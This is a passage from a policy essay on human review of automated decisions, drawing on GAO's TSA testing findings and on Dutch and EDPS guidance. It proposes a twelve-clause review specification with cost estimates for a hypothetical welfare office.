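| It worked | Catch rate and wrong-override rate from seeded, control and rechecked cases | The test cases were easier than the real errors |

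GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that the TSA, the American airport security agency, had problems with its own tests at each of these levels. TSA policy required airports to report their results from false threat images each month. But the agency had switched the software off on some new X-ray machines for an extended period because of compatibility problems, and some airports with older machines never sent in their results. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported nothing. The TSA had no process for checking that the data arrived. Someone who read only the policy would have concluded that every airport was testing its officers.

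### Who should run the tests and see the results

The TSA also ran covert tests, in which local staff recruited people to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and the officers did worse than in the local tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. One smaller airport had struggled to find anyone its officers wouldn't recognise. The gap later narrowed, which officials attributed to better communication with local managers about the contractor's findings.

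This is a good argument for an outside tester, but outsiders aren't always stricter. GAO also reports that when TSA staff took over the officers' annual proficiency tests from a different contractor, the pass rate fell because the staff scored less flexibly. A contractor that hopes to keep its client may be tempted to be lenient too, so the tester should answer to somebody who gains nothing from a good result, such as a regulator or a public audit office. The developer can suggest errors its system is prone to, but should not choose the cases.

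Reviewers should see their own misses soon afterwards, with the evidence they overlooked. Their managers need the totals and the types of error, but shouldn't get individual scores until there are enough cases to make them reliable. Senior managers and the regulator should get the full results, including how the tester built the cases, and the office should publish the catch rate and the wrong-override rate with uncertainty intervals. The woman's lawyer could then ask how many back-pay errors the reviewers had caught around the time they approved her suspension. A deployer that has to prove its review was real, as in Colorado, would also have better evidence than signatures.

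### How a deployer could game the tests

A deployer with a weak review could still pass by warning reviewers about the test week, giving them lighter caseloads until it is over, or routing the seeded cases to its best reviewer. Testing at random times throughout the year makes this harder. The tester can also compare the time reviewers spend on seeded cases with the time they spend on similar real ones. If they spend 15 minutes on seeded cases and three on real ones, the catch rate doesn't measure how well they review everyday cases.

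The deployer could also supply easy test cases, or reuse old ones until reviewers recognize them. The tester should pick the cases, retire them after use, and occasionally ask reviewers to guess which ones were tests. If reviewers guess much better than chance, the tester should discard the results.

A deployer can also distort the results after the test. A manager might drop five of the missed cases as "unrealistic", which would raise the score from 45 out of 60 (75%) to 45 out of 55 (82%). The tester can prevent this by setting the rules for excluding cases before the test and having someone who hasn't seen the results apply them. A deployer might also publish only the results from its good months. The regulator should know how many tests were due and treat a missing result as a failure until the deployer explains it.

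## What would a complete specification of human review contain?

Before anyone can test whether reviewers catch errors, someone has to decide how many cases they get, what they see and what happens if they fail. Two European regulators have covered these decisions in the most detail. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance in July 2025. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, published a report in September 2025 and a checklist in May 2026.

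### The Dutch guidance

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' guidance, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), consists largely of questions and examples under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025), contains the reasoning behind the questions.

On people, the draft asks whether reviewers could make the decision without the system and whether they can weigh facts that it ignores. For example, a misplaced comma can make an ordinary amount look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person's address is protected. On design, the authority warns that a red risk score suggests guilt, and that sorting people alphabetically by town could lead reviewers to investigate someone from Amsterdam more readily than someone from Zoetermeer.

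The authority also suggests mixing in randomly chosen people whom the system did not select, so that reviewers can't simply trust the selection. In the welfare office, a few hundred unflagged cases among 12,000 would hardly change what reviewers expect, but the office would learn from them what kinds of overpayment its system misses.

On process, the authority asks about reviewers' time, freedom to disagree and support. It reports that in Poland's profiling scheme, a trainer who had helped design the tool warned clerks not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". On governance, it wants the organisation to stay responsible for the outcome and to find out before launch how long a review takes. It also recommends giving reviewers deliberately misleading data or outputs, which describes a seeded case more clearly than the ICO's toolkit did.

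### What respondents criticised

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises the responses to the authority's draft guidance without naming the respondents. Several asked what legal status the guidance has, what counts as a "decision", and when a decision affects somebody "significantly". The final version leaves the last two questions open, and the authority promised further work on them. An organisation can therefore follow the guidance and still not know which of its decisions need a review.

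Other respondents argued that nobody can meaningfully review an algorithm if people can't understand its data and workings. Some thought that people should get involved before the system reaches a decision, not just review the finished one. Others asked whether an organisation that buys its software can demand changes from the developer, or has to accept design choices that limit its reviewers.

Respondents also warned that liability could shift to individual reviewers, whose presence could make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone else to account. They used the term "policy washing" for building political decisions into technology so that nobody answers for them later. One respondent wanted larger organisations to name a senior person responsible for the whole process. That would help the welfare office, because a reviewer can cancel a flag but can't decide to hire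 30 more reviewers.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) said in its own published response that intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable". These are sensible aims, but an office could not work out a staffing level from them.

The Dutch Tax Administration's case shows how much the guidance leaves to the organisation. It told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it used more than 100 tools to select tax returns and taxpayers for attention, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. It reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them and none for almost 15%. The authority replied in *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025) that the Tax Administration must assess whether this intervention is meaningful, and asked for a plan by 1 December 2025. Unless a specific law says otherwise, the authority wants significant consequences to follow only after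 a meaningful review. This makes clear when a person must step in, but the Tax Administration has to judge how much review is enough.

### The EDPS report and checklist

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions that organisations rely on in human review. Two are that the system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Three more are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and have the right intentions. The other seven are about how people and systems work together. Organisations assume that outputs don't influence reviewers' judgement, that a supervised decision isn't automated, that reviewers have the authority to disagree and a practical way to do so, that explanations help them, that a person and a machine do better together, and that review can make up for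 a poor system.

The report's closest example to the welfare office is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. It compared tax data with the income welfare recipients reported, and often sent debt notices without adequate human oversight. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because managers' targets rewarded volume. The EDPS uses this to illustrate the assumption about intentions. That label seems slightly misleading, since better-motivated employees would have faced the same targets, and changing the targets would probably have helped more.

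The EDPS also suggests that a welfare system should detect when income records conflict with what a person declared, and refer the case to a reviewer. This would catch some errors, but a system that counts back pay as current earnings has no signal that its result is wrong.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns the report into about 40 items that EU institutions can use to assess themselves. It is not a test of legal compliance. Some items go further than most laws: a maximum workload per shift, rest periods after demanding decisions, regular tests of how well reviewers decide without the system, and the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Two people should independently check high-impact decisions, such as withdrawing someone's funds.

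### Where both stop short of numbers

In its draft, the Dutch authority says there is no ideal review time because the time needed depends on context. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the final version as requiring "manageable workloads". The EDPS calls for "sufficient time" in its report and a workload quota in its checklist, but gives no figure for either. It also says a system that needs "frequent" intervention should not go live. The welfare office's system gets one flag in ten wrong, and the office could argue that this is or is not frequent.

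The checklist does offer one example figure, an audit of 10% of decision logs. For the welfare office, that means 1,200 cases a month, or 288 hours of work if experienced staff decide each one unaided. An office with 200 decisions would check only 20, too few to learn much. The sample size should depend on how precisely the office needs to know its error rate, which a fixed percentage does not take into account.

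Neither the European laws nor the two regulators tell organisations to set and publish their own review times, although the EDPS says there is an "urgent need" for standard ways of measuring whether oversight works.

### Twelve clauses for the welfare office

A specification for the welfare office could look like this. The review times and costs behind it are the invented ones used throughout.

| Clause | Requirement and threshold | Basis |
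|---|---|---|
| 1. Quality of flags | Before launch and every quarter, staff decide a random sample of each type of flag from the evidence. The system stops raising any type that is wrong more than 20% of the time | Judgement |
| 2. Cases reviewed | A reviewer decides every flag before a payment stops. If nobody has read the case, the payment continues | Judgement; in the EU, also law unless a statute allows automation |
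| 3. Time | The office plans 9, 24 or 54 minutes a case, depending on its type. It measures again every year and after any change to the system or the rule | Measurement for the minutes; judgement for the interval |
| 4. Workload | No reviewer gets more than 400 cases a month, weighted by length, or has a speed target. The office hires enough staff to keep them busy 85% of the time | Evidence for a cap and against targets; judgement for the 85% |
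| 5. Information | Reviewers see the whole file, with at least one document that the system did not use and that comes from a separate original record | Evidence that reviewers need facts the system lacks; judgement for the number |
| 6. Hearing the person | In cases with back pay, two jobs or missing records, the office sends the person its figures and allows 14 days for a reply before suspending. Silence does not count as agreement | Judgement |
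| 7. Order | Reviewers record their own finding before they see the system's reasons and recommendation | Weak and mixed evidence |
| 8. Authority | Reviewers can cancel a flag without consent, in no more steps than confirming it takes. Nobody sets a target for agreement | Evidence from workplaces, but no experiments |
| 9. Records | The office keeps the full review page until the person can no longer appeal or sue, and for at least six months | The AI Act's minimum for system logs; judgement for the rest |
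| 10. Testing | Each month an outside tester adds 60 seeded cases and 60 control cases. Reviewers must catch at least 45 errors and wrongly cancel no more than 10 controls | Statistics for the sample; judgement for the standard |
| 11. Recurring faults | A reviewer who finds the same fault three times in a week can pause that type of flag. A named senior manager has five working days to fix the fault or explain why the flags should resume | Judgement |
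| 12. Failed tests | After one failure, the tester repeats the test within two weeks. After a second, suspensions stop until reviewers pass, and the office rechecks every suspension since the last pass | Judgement |

Most of the thresholds rest on judgement, though some are easier to defend than others. For clause 1, the office's cost figures would justify raising a type of flag until about half were wrong, provided that reviewers read each one properly. The 20% limit is much stricter because a public office should not keep questioning people's income on the basis of flags that are so often wrong, even if the cost figures justify it.

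The pass mark of 45 in clause 10 allows a margin below the 83% of errors, or about 50 of 60, that an 18-minute review should catch under the invented formula. A real office would instead start from what its experienced staff catch without a timer. Reviewers who catch 83% on average would still score below 45 in about 4% of tests by chance, while those who average only 60% would reach 45 in about 1%. The limit for control cases has a similar margin, assuming that careful reviewers cancel 10% of them. With both limits applied, good reviewers would fail about one test in 14, but would fail two in a row only about one time in 200.

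That is one reason for clause 12 to require a second failure before a pause. The other is the cost of pausing. If the office stopped all suspensions for two weeks, it would lose about $1 million in overpayments. If it instead kept reviewers who caught only half the errors for those two weeks, about 200 more people would wrongly lose their payments, which at $1,000 each is $200,000 of harm. But those people are poorer than the office, so they should get their money back with compensation as soon as a recheck identifies them. A full recheck would cost about $113,000 for each month it covered, which also gives managers a strong reason to avoid a second failure.

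### What it would cost

The table compares ways of handling one month's flags. It uses the earlier figures: a wrongful suspension does $1,000 of harm, an overpayment left running costs $200, and reviewers wrongly cancel 5% of correct flags. The total is wages plus both kinds of harm.

| Option | Reviewers | Wages | People wrongly suspended | Overpayments left running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
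| Read every flag for 3.6 minutes, as now | 6 | $26,000 | 840 | 540 | $970,000 |
| Review every flag properly | 36 | $156,000 | 200 | 540 | $460,000 |
| Review 2,040 properly and suspend the rest unread | 6 | $26,000 | 1,030 | 90 | $1,070,000 |
| Review 2,040 properly and keep paying the rest | 6 | $26,000 | 30 | 9,060 | $1,870,000 |
| Use a narrower system and review all 6,000 of its flags | 20 | $86,000 | 40 | 5,390, mostly small | $430,000 |
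| Suspend nobody until the office has heard them | 46 | $199,000 | 60 | 1,570 | $570,000 |

Reviewing every flag properly costs $130,000 a month more in wages than the present practice and prevents about $640,000 of harm. Reviewing fewer flags saves those wages but causes much larger losses. If the office suspends the unread cases, about a thousand claimants lose money they are entitled to. If it keeps paying in those cases, the public loses about $1.8 million.

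The narrower system has the lowest total cost. In this example, it interprets back pay correctly and ignores small overpayments that cost the office $40 each on average, so only 5% of its flags are wrong. Its remaining cases are larger and take 20 minutes each. It would no longer be the cheapest option if the overpayments it ignored cost more than about $47 each on average, so the office would need to know their average cost before changing the system. The table leaves out the cost of making the change.

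The estimate for hearing everyone first is based on five extra minutes a case, a catch rate of 95%, and 10% of correct suspensions being delayed past the next payday. Most of the extra cost comes from those delays. If the office could write to people early enough to keep the delayed share below about 5%, hearing everyone would cost less overall than reviewing the files alone. Even at 10%, it would be worth the money if a wrongful suspension did more than about $1,800 of harm, which is quite possible for a family that misses its rent.

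Clause 6 is a compromise, because it requires a hearing only in the 40% of cases where the person is most likely to know something that isn't in the file. The specification as written would need 40 reviewers for 12,000 flags, at about $173,000 a month. The test cases would add roughly $3,400 to review them and to have two caseworkers confirm each answer, plus the outside tester's fee. Testing is one of the cheapest parts of the specification, so an office that could afford nothing else should at least run the test cases.

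The specification leaves out the EDPS's second reviewer for every withdrawal of funds. Rereading each confirmed flag would take about 31 more reviewers and $134,000 a month. At best it would prevent another 165 wrongful suspensions, but it would also lead the office to cancel about 500 more correct flags. On these figures it would not be worth the cost, especially since a second reviewer tends to miss some of the same things as the first. A second reviewer would make more sense for decisions that do greater and more lasting harm, such as removing a child from home.

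### Whether this would become another checklist

An office could fill in the review page for every case, keep the pages for years, and still have reviewers who don't think about what they enter. The Dutch authority says its draft is not a checklist and warns that a long list of questions can distract people from whether the decision is ethical in the first place, which is also a risk with these twelve clauses.

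Clauses 1 and 10 offer some protection because they measure results. An office can tick a box for "reviewers have enough time", but ticking a box won't make its reviewers catch 45 of 60 errors. The office should be able to drop any other clause if an outside tester compares reviewers who work with and without it and finds that those without it do no worse. Clause 7 would be a good candidate, since there is limited evidence for having reviewers decide before they see the output. Testing clauses this way would shorten the specification over time, whereas official checklists more often grow.

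Clauses 2, 6 and 8 should stay whatever the tests show, because they also protect people's right to an answer. A claimant can reasonably want somebody to hear her before her income stops, even if this would not change the decision.

Records can also do harm. Polish clerks were reluctant to correct profiles partly because the system logged every change, and the Dutch authority notes that monitoring reviewers can discourage them from questioning the system. This is another reason for the welfare office to record confirmations in as much detail as cancellations. The office should also use the test results to change the work before it considers disciplining anyone. The EDPS similarly wants failures to prompt a search for causes, such as a badly designed screen, rather than for a scapegoat.

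### Whether the cost would push offices to automate fully

With proper review, the office correctly suspends about 10,260 people a month and avoids about $2 million of overpayments. Wages for the review are a modest 8% of that amount.

But an office that considers only its own budget might still prefer no review. If 5% of the 1,200 people it wrongly suspended appealed, and it paid each appellant $1,000, full automation would cost $60,000 a month. Reviewing every flag properly would cost about $273,000 a month, counting the overpayments that reviewers let through. An office in the EU would need a law before it could automate, while a British office could automate now if it provided the safeguards.

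The objection is right about incentives, and a strict standard for human review could make things worse if the law sets no similar standard for decisions made without it. It would be better to apply the same limit on errors to both. After proper review, about 1.9% of the office's suspensions would still be wrong. The office could reasonably suspend people automatically if an outside tester found that the system alone had an error rate no higher than that, and if people could still get a quick review afterwards.

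This would also allow full automation when reviewing every flag is no longer worth the cost, which on the office's figures happens once fewer than about 2.7% of flags are wrong. An office that reached that point by improving its system would have helped claimants more than an office that hired 30 reviewers to correct a bad system.

### Decisions too fast or too numerous to review

Large numbers alone rarely make review impossible. At five minutes each, reviewing the 300,000 claims Cigna denied in two months would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time over those two months. Cigna might object to the cost, but the review would be feasible, and the company could reduce the work by denying fewer claims.

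Some decisions leave no time for human review. A bank that checks a million card payments a day for fraud would need about 4,800 people to spend two minutes on each, and customers would have to wait at the till. Paying someone to approve the fraud blocks in bulk would not help any customer.

The bank can often limit what the software does without a person. Software might hold one payment for an hour, while only a person could close the account. The Dutch authority asked for something similar from the Tax Administration, whose software may pick out a return for attention but should not cause significant consequences before a meaningful review. The limit has to cover the total effect, because ten one-hour holds in a row can leave someone without money for the day.

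A strong appeals process suits decisions that the organisation can reverse quickly and fully. The bank could let customers release a payment from their phones after proving who they are, and reach a person within minutes if that fails. Appeals would help more people if the organisation reopened every case with the same fault after one appeal succeeded. For example, if back pay caused 300 of the welfare office's wrongful suspensions and 5% of the people affected appealed, the office could use those 15 appeals to find the other 285 cases.

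Institutional oversight, such as Green's proposal for public approval before launch, works best for large numbers of decisions. A random sample of 600 decisions can estimate a 10% error rate to within about 2.4 percentage points, whether it is drawn from 12,000 decisions or a million. The EDPS supports approval before launch and describes Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", in which rules are designed on the assumption that overseers may fail or serve their own interests. Under Laux's proposal, the organisation would have to justify the system in writing, several people with narrow powers and limited terms would oversee it, affected people could sue, and the public would see test results.

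As the EDPS acknowledges, sampling finds errors only after they have done harm, so it needs to be combined with appeals and someone with the power to switch the system off.

None of this is enough when a wrong decision does severe, irreversible harm. If the police arrest someone because of a bad match, an appeal can't undo the night in the cell, and a sample at the end of the year comes too late. An organisation should not automate such a decision if there is no time to review it properly. The EDPS takes the same view of systems that break the law or violate fundamental rights, and would also reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright. Not automating has drawbacks too, since people can be slow, inconsistent and prejudiced. But an officer who has to look for other evidence before making an arrest at least has a chance to find out that the match is wrong.
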